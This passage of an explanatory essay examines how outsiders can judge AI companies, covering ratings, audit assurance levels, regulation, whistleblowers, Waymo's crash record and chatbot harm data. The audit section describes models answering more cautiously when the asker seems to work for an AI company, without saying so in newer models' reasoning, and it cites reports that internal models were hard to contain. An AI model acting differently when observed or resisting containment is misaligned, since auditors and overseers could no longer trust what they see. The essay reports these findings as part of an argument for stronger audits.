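Companies can also learn what raters reward. Wan and colleagues found that the five large developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all scored in the middle of the Transparency Index. They suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to aim for a high one. The Future of Life Institute presents its recommendations to companies as ways to improve future scores "with relatively modest effort". Some of them, such as restoring a promise to pause, would take much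 more effort than that. But a grade that a company can raise with little effort is weak evidence of its character.

Raters can answer that their work is meant to change companies as well as measure them, and there is some evidence that it does. In 2024, the companies in the Transparency Index disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Journalists and customers could use that information even if a company released it only to improve its score. This defence is weaker now that fewer companies take part, and more disclosure doesn't make a score a reliable guide to conduct. The Future of Life Institute doesn't ask the public to rely on grades alone. Its reviewers concluded that AI safety needs "external verification" to be credible, meaning that somebody has to check the company reports that the reviewers had to accept as true.

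## What can auditors and insiders establish?

In an audit, an independent party checks a company's claims or practices using information the public doesn't have. An audit can test some of the reports that raters have to accept as true. The company's employees see the same kind of information every day, and a few talk about it.

### How an audit works

Suppose a developer claims that it never releases a model until its safety team has approved the results of tests for dangerous abilities. To make the claim checkable, an auditor would first settle which models and tests it covers and who has to approve. She then needs a standard for judging what she finds. If she uses only the developer's own policy, a company that perfectly follows a bad policy will pass. Brundage and colleagues, who in January 2026 proposed a system of audits for the most advanced developers, would also use regulations and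 the industry's best practices.

Next she asks for access to the release checklists, the test logs and the staff who gave the approvals. She reruns a sample of the tests, confirms that the model the company tested is the one it sold, and compares the date of each approval with the launch date. Ideally she has written down her questions and pass marks before seeing any results, so that she can't adjust them to fit. If the company withholds records without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues say she should count this against it, as financial auditors do.

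Suppose an auditor finds that the safety team gave two of its last ten approvals after the product had launched. The company can correct factual errors in her draft. Her final report includes any remaining objections, what she examined, what she left out, and how confident she is and why. The board gets the full report, while the public may get a redacted one. The company might then add software that blocks a launch until the safety team approves it, and the auditor would have to return to check whether the software works.

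Brundage and colleagues expect companies to fix some problems before the auditor publishes. These early fixes make products safer, but they can also make a company's habits look better than they were.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Audits differ greatly in depth, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence each kind deserves.

| Level | Time | What the auditor can see | What she could catch | What she could miss |
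|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Practice that differs from the documents; anything the company hides |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Parts of the model's internal workings, safety records, and staff in several departments | Sloppiness, selective use of test results, and policies that staff ignore | Problems in areas she didn't sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
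| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model in full, and any process or decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring equipment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, with tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1 the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them, while at AAL-2 she relies mainly on evidence she has gathered herself. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced companies.

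The level matters because a clean report is only informative if a careless company would probably have failed. Suppose careful companies get a clean report 95% of the time. If the audit catches 30% of careless companies, a clean report should raise a user's confidence that the company is careful from 50% to only 58%. If it catches 90% of them, her confidence should rise to 90%. A bad report from the weaker audit should lower her confidence from 50% to 14%. A weak audit is therefore useful mainly for the problems it might expose, and a company that advertises passing one has given its customers little reason to trust it.

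### What auditors have completed so far

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues rated the best current practice, such as METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report, at AAL-1. They thought AAL-2 audits would become feasible by the middle of the year. Three of the paper's many authors worked at METR, so the AAL-1 rating was not an entirely independent judgement of METR's work.

Auditors have since gained much more access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's, and that METR would publish its results. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

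METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's access resembles AAL-2, but AAL-2 calls for months of work and a wider look at the company. METR addressed one question and published only three weeks after Anthropic announced the arrangement. So auditors have completed at least one deeper assessment since January, but nobody appears to have published an audit that clearly reaches AAL-2.

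Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers advance faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose which of them depended on redacted material. It also acknowledged that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement about this material instead of Anthropic's. That is an improvement if METR is competent and independent, but readers still can't check the reasoning themselves.

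On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access.

More audits should follow. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Stan (2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. The agreement is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

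### What can spoil an audit

The companies will choose their own auditors and usually pay them. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, which collapsed in accounting scandals, as warnings of what can happen when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* draws a more hopeful lesson from Enron, that auditors have to be careful because one fraud can destroy them, as it destroyed Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen. But Arthur Andersen signed Enron's accounts despite that risk.

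Financial auditors often treat 10% or 15% of their firm's income as the most it can safely earn from one client. There are so few frontier developers that specialist AI auditors may be unable to stay below that limit. Even auditors who take no fee can depend on a developer for resources. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in used credits that OpenAI paid for, and its headline puts the cost at $400,000. Brundage and colleagues expected an entire AAL-1 audit to cost that much.

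Friendship can also compromise an auditor. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges concludes that METR is not a meaningful check, partly because Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. Social ties may be a bigger problem when auditors work inside the company. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes the law professor Lilian Edwards, who calls embedding auditors "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

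Gyges goes too far, because METR told readers how much Anthropic had redacted, and an auditor anxious to please would have preferred to play that down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared such evaluators to bank supervisors, but Gyges is right that METR lacks a supervisor's power, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

An honest auditor can still mislead people if the audit is narrow. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that customers may mistake a favourable report on a few controls for an endorsement of the whole system. She criticises the White House agreement for not defining who may audit or what independence requires. Her firm sells AI audits and could gain from stricter rules, but the timetable supports her. The companies must hire an auditor by 31 December but have until 31 January to adopt minimum internal standards for their safety controls. An auditor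 could therefore start work a month before there are standards to audit against.

Even a broad audit of a developer would leave out its business customers. Brundage and colleagues do not cover companies that only deploy other firms' models, so the travel agency that takes commissions from hotels would need a separate audit.

Short or shallow access also limits what auditors can establish. A model can change soon after the auditor leaves, so Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to expire automatically when the conditions they were based on change. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving auditors a million documents is as useless as giving them none. He said they mainly need to talk to people, who can tell them which documents matter.

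The standard that auditors apply may be weak. Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted criteria detailed enough for auditing frontier AI. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to design tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Two auditors could therefore examine the same company in good faith and disagree about whether it passed.

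Deliberate deception is the hardest problem. A company could give the auditor a better-behaved model than the one it sells. At AAL-2, she might detect the switch by comparing statistical patterns in the two models' output. But a similar comparison would not have caught Volkswagen, which sold the same cars it submitted for testing. Researchers exposed that fraud by measuring emissions on the road.

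AI models may also behave differently for an auditor even if the company did not intend it. Krywko describes an experiment in which Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the person asking appeared to work for an AI company. Some older models mentioned the person's identity in their written reasoning, but newer models do not.

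Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour without cues that it is being tested, the equivalent of testing a car on the road. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that reviewing random conversations doesn't let auditors anticipate new problems. He is right, but auditors could run tests as well as sample real use, and a large difference between the two sets of results would be a warning.

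### The industry's view

The Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, takes a more limited view of what outsiders should do. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) endorses outside assessment "where appropriate", as a complement to a company's internal work. Assessors can confirm the company's results, try to overturn them with different methods, or supply expertise that the company lacks. The Forum would give them "only the minimum" information they need, to protect trade secrets and model weights. The report does not cover wider auditing practices or checks on whether companies obey regulations.

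The Forum has good reason to be cautious, because few organisations can do this work well and each additional person with access to a model's weights could leak them. The report also acknowledges the weaknesses of cheaper methods. For example, a reviewer who reads only the company's documents learns how its safeguards are supposed to work but may not learn how they perform under stress.

But an assessor in this system mainly helps a developer judge its model, whereas users need someone to help them judge the developer. If the developer decides when to invite assessors and how much to show them, it can invite them when it expects to pass. The Forum itself reports that outsiders who rerun a company's tests often find "subtle but important issues", including errors in how the company ran them, which is a reason to go further.

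### What a certificate attests

Many business customers will see a certificate long before they see an audit report. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Developers and deployers can seek certification from an outside body, which checks that they have a working management system. That system includes policies, named people responsible for them, procedures for assessing risks and effects on people, and a process for correcting failures.

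The certificate does not certify that a model is accurate, honest or safe, and it may cover only some of the organisation's products. The organisation also sets many of its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the travel agency could be certified even if its assistant favours hotels that pay commission, as long as the agency had considered this and followed its procedures. Still, the certificate is stronger evidence than a statement of principles, because an outsider has checked that the procedures exist and that staff use them.

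Newer schemes add technical tests. Desai describes one that combines SOC 2, an established examination of companies' controls, such as those for security, with AIUC-1, a certification that includes testing AI agents. Testers repeat their work every quarter, which partly addresses the problem of products changing after a test.

### What the law requires

Two American state laws and a European code require more of large developers than certification does. The table shows their main provisions as of December 2026.

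| Duty | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Voluntary, but a way to meet binding duties under the AI Act |
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Give it to the EU's AI Office; publish a summary where this is needed to reduce risk |
| Follow the framework | Yes; penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Yes; up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Yes, for companies that sign |
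| Report serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside review | No compulsory audit; must disclose how far outsiders were involved | No compulsory audit | Independent evaluators for the riskiest models, with exceptions |
| Whistleblowing | Protects staff who work on the gravest risks; requires an anonymous internal channel | No protection of its own; general labour law applies | No retaliation; staff must hear about the company's policy every year |

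The duty to follow the framework matters most for trust because it turns a voluntary promise into one a state can enforce. SB 53 also bans materially false statements about whether a company is following its framework. The company can still rewrite the framework, but in California it must publish any important change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

These rules cover a narrow range of harms. SB 53 mainly addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Brundage and colleagues found that neither state law covers harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, which the European code covers in part. Users also won't be able to compare companies by their California incident reports, because the state will publish only anonymous summaries.

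Audits are becoming compulsory, though. According to the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws, Illinois enacted one in 2026 that requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. California passed two laws, one to set standards for auditors and another to keep a register of them and bar anyone unregistered from auditing AI. Stan reports that the state is to certify auditors by 2028. Companies could still pay their auditors under an official register, but auditors removed from it would lose the right to audit AI.

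### Employees as witnesses

Employees can know things an auditor might not think to ask about, such as which test a manager cancelled. But their silence is reassuring only if they are free to speak. In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024), Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI responded that it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it dropped the terms. Former staff bound by such terms may keep quiet even if the company is reckless, so users can't treat their silence as evidence that it is careful.

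A good whistleblowing policy lets staff report a concern anonymously, guarantees a reply and gives them someone else to report to if managers ignore them. SB 53 requires some of this, but it protects staff who report to managers and authorities, not those who talk to journalists. Much of what the public knows about AI companies comes from people who spoke without this protection.

The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that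 it slows down when necessary.

Both left well-paid jobs, so they probably meant what they said, but leaving is weaker evidence that they were right. Coxon's warning is partly a forecast, and company insiders may have little advantage over informed outsiders in making one. In the same newsletter, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and has stayed, also put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he judged current models low-risk. People who agree that AI is dangerous can therefore disagree about whether to work at Anthropic.

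Robinson's testimony bears more on trust in the company. Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that raters and customers rely on, and few people were better placed to know how OpenAI produced them. But "broken" is too vague to check. A statement that a manager had removed a particular test result from a particular report would be much stronger evidence, and OpenAI could answer it directly.

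Axios reported more widespread doubts in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026). Many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, and both companies had found these models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. The story is more credible because neither reply, as Axios reported them, contradicts the employees' main concern. But "many" could mean a few dozen people or half the staff.

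People who speak out are unlikely to be typical of their colleagues. Some researchers join an AI company because they already fear the technology, and the most worried are the most likely to resign. A few may have personal grievances. Reporters also have little reason to write about someone who thinks everything is fine. Staff who stay are a biased sample too. They may own shares whose value depends on the company's reputation, and may have got used to practices that would alarm a newcomer.

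A large company will also lose an occasional employee in protest however well it behaves. If public resignations of this kind happened independently, on average once a year at a careful company and five times a year at a careless one of the same size, the careful company would have at least one in 63% of years and the careless one in 99%. Learning that there was at least one resignation in a year should therefore lower a user's confidence that the company is careful from 50% to only 39%. Five or more in a year should lower it far more, because that would happen in over half of years at the careless company and in fewer than one in 200 at the careful one. In practice one resignation may encourage others, so a cluster is somewhat weaker evidence than this calculation suggests.

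An auditor could correct for much of this bias by interviewing a random sample of current and former employees. She could ask 50 of them the same questions in confidence, such as whether a manager had ever pressed them to soften a safety finding. If 20 said yes, the company couldn't dismiss them as a few disgruntled people. She could then ask to see the original drafts of those findings.

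## What can a record of real-world outcomes show?

Auditors and employees can describe how a company works, but users also need to know how often its products harm people. To show this, a record needs a defined harm, such as a crash that injures someone, and a count of how often it happened. It also needs a measure of exposure (the number of times the harm could have happened) and a fair comparison. Someone independent needs to check all of these.

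The part of the record most often missing is exposure, or how much a system was used. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, reviewed the crash reports that self-driving car companies filed with the US government from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that a person would probably have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), 89 of them involved Waymo vehicles and 10 involved vehicles from Zoox, a smaller rival. Waymo had about nine times as many crashes, but if its cars drove twenty times as far, Zoox's crashed more often per mile. Outsiders can't compare the two rates, because companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage.

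Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that the same problem affects other AI products. Regulators collect crash reports to spot defects. Crash counts can serve that purpose well, but they can't rank companies because they depend on both how safely a system behaves and how much people use it. Because mileage data is missing, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the types of crash that driverless cars and human drivers have. This can reveal a car's weak points, but a company with a small share of its crashes at junctions may still have more junction crashes per mile than anyone else.

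### The rule of three

Many products have a record with no known failures, and there is a simple way to work out how much that proves. Suppose people have used a product n times, each use is independent of the others, and it has never failed. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual convention, we rule out any failure rate that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate we can't rule out is therefore the one for which:

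(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, a product that has been used 1,000 times without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 0.3%, with 95% confidence. If customers use the product a million times a day, that rate would mean 3,000 failures a day. Ruling out a rate above one in a million, with the same confidence, would take three million uses without a failure.

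Real records are usually weaker evidence than the number of uses suggests. A thousand bookings at the same hotel are not independent tests, because an assistant that handles one correctly will probably handle the rest correctly too. Users may also miss failures. If they notice only one in ten, 1,000 uses without a complaint are compatible with a failure rate of about 3%.

When a model is updated, the old version's record is weaker evidence about the new one. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 clean uses were of the old version and 100 were of the new one. If we count only those 100, the new version's failure rate could be as high as 3%. This is too strict if the update was small, because the old record is still relevant. Counting each old use as half a use would give 550 uses and an upper limit of about 0.55%. But using a half is a judgement, and usually only the company knows how much the model changed.

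### Waymo's record on city streets

Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has published one of the most complete safety records of any AI company. It both develops its driving software and operates the cars, so it has data on crashes and mileage. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes over these miles with those of human drivers.

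| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Anyone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row is based on about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Because so few crashes leave room for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, which is large even at the low end.

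The human crash rates come from police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts them for where its cars drive, because busy districts have more crashes than quiet ones. It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. The average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's rate with human crashes per mile would make Waymo look almost twice as dangerous relative to human drivers as it is.

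The injury comparison includes a more debatable adjustment. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate to account for them. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74% but not disappear.

The human average also includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. Waymo argues that this is the right comparison for measuring its effect on current road safety. A passenger who would otherwise ride with a sober, careful friend gains less, but nobody knows how much less because there are no good figures for how far sober people drive. The age of the cars seems to matter little. In a study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo, Waymo's injury claims were 92% lower than those for all human-driven vehicles and 90% lower than those for recent models.

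Peer reviewers have checked the method, but not the latest results. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles, following an earlier paper on 7.1 million. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) describes Waymo's figures for more than 220 million miles as peer-reviewed. This overstates the extent of peer review, because nearly four-fifths of the current mileage came after the period covered by the 2025 paper.

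The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). It compared about 50 million driverless miles with human driving in four cities and found that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police and 81% fewer injury crashes. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The technical paper, *Rise of the machines*, concedes that researchers can't keep reading crash descriptions one by one as fleets grow.

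IIHS still relied on Waymo's mileage and crash reports. Lin and colleagues point out that the company with the most complete data also has an interest in the result. Waymo reduces this problem by publishing its data and the official number of each crash report, so others can repeat the calculation. The law also requires Waymo to report these crashes, and regulators can investigate if it leaves any out.

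### What the average can hide

In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so today's cars may differ from those that drove many of the miles. Waymo replies that most of its miles are recent, and that splitting them by software version would leave too few crashes to compare. Both points are fair, but when the total mileage is large, a recent decline in safety can barely change the overall figure. If new software had doubled the injury crash rate over the last 20 million miles, Waymo would have had about 13 extra crashes, and the headline figure would have been 81% instead of 82%.

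The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* quotes Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon, who thinks Waymo must drive a billion miles before anyone can judge its effect on deaths. About 36,640 people die on American roads in a year, and Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles, or roughly 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, even a company with no deaths would have to drive about 260 million miles to show that its rate was no worse than this. Average drivers would have about 11 deaths over a billion miles, enough to distinguish a much safer company from them. Waymo agrees that it doesn't yet have enough miles to draw conclusions about deaths.

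Koopman adds that Waymo has driven mostly in good conditions. It doesn't yet have a record in heavy snow, for example, and it suspended service in San Antonio after floodwater on a road swept away one of its cars.

### The freeway ban

Waymo's safety figures also exclude freeways, where it has driven too few miles for a comparison. It began taking passengers on freeways in California in November 2025. After its cars entered construction zones, California restricted the service in May 2026, and Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that the company later issued a recall over the problem. Waymo gradually resumed the rides from late July.

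The problem returned, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes company documents that list eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Another Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo again paused freeway rides nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. It was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

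Waymo says that none of the closed-lane incidents led to a collision or injury. That is consistent with its definition of harm, and the 11 incidents would not have changed its crash rates even if those rates had included freeways. But 11 incidents are too few to show that the risk was low. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, each could have had a chance of causing a collision as high as 24%, or higher if incidents on the same day were not independent. Construction workers would reasonably want near misses in the record too. Even then, we couldn't tell whether Waymo is worse than human drivers at avoiding closed lanes without knowing its freeway mileage and how often human drivers enter them.

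The failed fixes are more worrying than the number of incidents. Waymo's cars began entering construction zones again after the company had taken corrective action. Waymo also recalled its software in December 2025 because cars were passing stopped school buses. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents under investigation happened after Waymo said it had updated every affected car. Waymo relies on internal tests to decide when new software is ready, and these cases give users reason to doubt that the tests always catch what they should. The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets still holds, so a passenger could reasonably trust Waymo for a trip across Phoenix but refuse to ride on a freeway.

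### Why chatbots have no comparable record

It is much harder to build a record like Waymo's for a chatbot.

| What a record needs | Robotaxi | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Defined harm | A crash that injures someone | Bad advice, emotional dependence or a worsened crisis, which people may not notice or agree on |
| Count | Crash reports that companies must file | Mostly news stories, complaints and lawsuits |
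| Exposure | Miles driven | Conversations or users, which companies count but seldom publish in useful detail |
| Comparison | People driving on the same streets | Unclear: a friend, a search engine, a professional or nobody |
| Independent check | Regulators and researchers | Outsiders who usually can't see the conversations |

Two public collections are meant to fill part of this gap. The AI Incident Database gathers reports of harm or near harm involving AI systems. Members of the public submit the reports, often from the news, and editors group those about the same event into one incident. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to find and group news stories from around the world. It counts both incidents, in which AI contributed to harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could have.

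Neither collection can provide a rate of harm, because both depend heavily on what journalists choose to cover and neither records how many people used each product without coming to harm. As with Waymo and Zoox, the product with more incidents may simply be used more, and reporters also pay more attention to famous products. These collections are better for learning what can go wrong than for choosing a company. Legal reporting requirements don't solve the problem, since they cover only the most serious incidents.

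AI companies could calculate some rates themselves, and a few have begun to. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users at the time, so these were about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) found that 2.9% of conversations with its chatbot were for emotional purposes such as these. This figure can't be compared with OpenAI's, because OpenAI counted users who showed signs of a possible crisis, while Anthropic counted conversations, most of which involved no crisis.

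Unlike the incident collections, these figures have a denominator, but they measure how many users are in distress, not how many the chatbot harmed. Some people in any group of 800 million will be suicidal whatever software they use. OpenAI also reported that its newest model followed the company's guidelines in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous model. These results don't show what happened to real users.

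A more useful record would come from outside clinicians who reviewed a random sample of real crisis conversations, with names removed, and counted the dangerous replies. If they read 3,000 and found none, the true rate could still be 0.1%. With 1.2 million such users a week and one conversation each, there could be up to 1,200 dangerous conversations a week. The reviewers would also need some way to learn how people fared afterwards, since transcripts don't show this.

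### What a deployer has to find out for itself

A developer's record may not apply to a deployer's customers, even if the developer measured it honestly. Suppose a hospital buys a model that detects 80% of patients with a dangerous infection and wrongly flags 10% of those without it. On a ward where 20% of patients have the infection, two-thirds of its alerts will be correct. On a ward where only 2% have it, the model's error rates will be the same, but only 14% of its alerts will be correct, and staff would soon learn to ignore them.

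The best-known warning is the case of Epic, a supplier of electronic patient records. Hundreds of American hospitals used its model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Epic had reported that the model would rank a patient with sepsis above one without it 76% to 83% of the time. In Michigan it did so 63% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. It missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all stays, and only about one alert in eight was correct. Epic later revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' records.

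A hospital can find problems with a new model before they affect anyone by running it silently. The model scores real patients, staff don't see the scores, and the hospital later compares the scores with what happened. This comparison is harder after launch, because if a doctor acts on a correct warning and prevents the illness, the warning will look like a false alarm. The hospital therefore needs a similar group of patients whose doctors don't see the warnings, at least for a while.

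*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without an assistant built on an OpenAI model, across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the assistant. Penda had to coach its staff and track whether they acted on serious warnings, so a clinic that simply switched on the same model might see less benefit. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the groups. OpenAI researchers helped write the study, so it was not fully independent of the developer.

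Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) found in *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* that 61% of hospitals using predictive models had tested the models' accuracy on local data, and 44% had tested them for bias. A patient can therefore ask her hospital whether it has tested a model on people like her, when it last did so, and whether the developer has changed the model since.

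Deployers outside medicine can check outcomes that a developer never sees. The travel agency, for instance, knows what each customer paid. Every month it could take a random sample of bookings and look up the cheapest equivalent room available when each booking was made. This would reveal overcharging that satisfied customers never complain about.

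## How does a company act when doing right costs it something?

Suppose the travel agency finds that its assistant has overcharged 500 customers, none of whom noticed. It could quietly fix the assistant and keep the money. A merely prudent company, which treats users well only when that is in its interest, would refund them if it expected a journalist or regulator to find out, while a company with integrity would refund them anyway. As with any costly signal, a refund distinguishes the two companies only if it costs more than the prudent one expects to lose by keeping quiet. Real cases are seldom this clear, because doing the decent thing is often also legally required or good for a company's reputation.

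### Conversations as training data

AI companies want users' conversations, which show what people ask for and where the models fail. Many users would rather not have a company keep and learn from what they type about their health or their marriage. Many people never change the default setting, so it largely determines whether the company can do this.

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. Anthropic had kept most consumer chats out of training until August 2025, when it announced that it would use them unless people refused, and that it would keep the chats of those who agreed for up to five years instead of 30 days. It gave existing users several weeks to decide, but the sharing switch was already on in the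 window where they made the choice.

The advance notice was good conduct, but a merely prudent company would have given it too, because the US Federal Trade Commission had warned in 2024 that quietly changing terms to use people's data for AI could be unfair or deceptive. Leaving data sharing off by default would have been much better evidence. If one user in ten changes the setting regardless of the default, a company can train on chats from 90% of its users when sharing starts on, but only 10% when it starts off.

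Business customers got the opposite default. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic trained on their data unless they agreed. Businesses have lawyers and can take large contracts elsewhere, so the difference seems to reflect their bargaining power more than a principle about privacy.

*Two-thirds of AI companies fail to clearly explain what happens* (Sandle, 2026) takes its title from the result of a study of how openly companies describe their use of data. An unclear policy doesn't prove misuse, and some policies may be unclear partly because lawyers wrote them for other lawyers. But a plain explanation, like a statement of principles, is so easy to write that we learn more about a company when it's missing than when it's there.

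### Advertisements beside the answers

The travel assistant that favours paying hotels was an invented example, but the same conflict now arises in a large business. In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called combining advertising with AI "uniquely unsettling", according to NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026). On 16 January 2026, when internal documents reportedly projected a $14 billion loss, the company announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT. Senator Markey's office pointed out in a letter that OpenAI had denied testing them only weeks before. The denial may have been accurate, since the test started in February, but it was not very forthcoming.

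The ads go to adults on the free plan and Go, the cheapest paid plan. Advertisers bid in an auction that also considers each ad's relevance to the conversation, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). By 31 August, ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By late October they had reached 89 countries, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported more than 100,000 advertisers.

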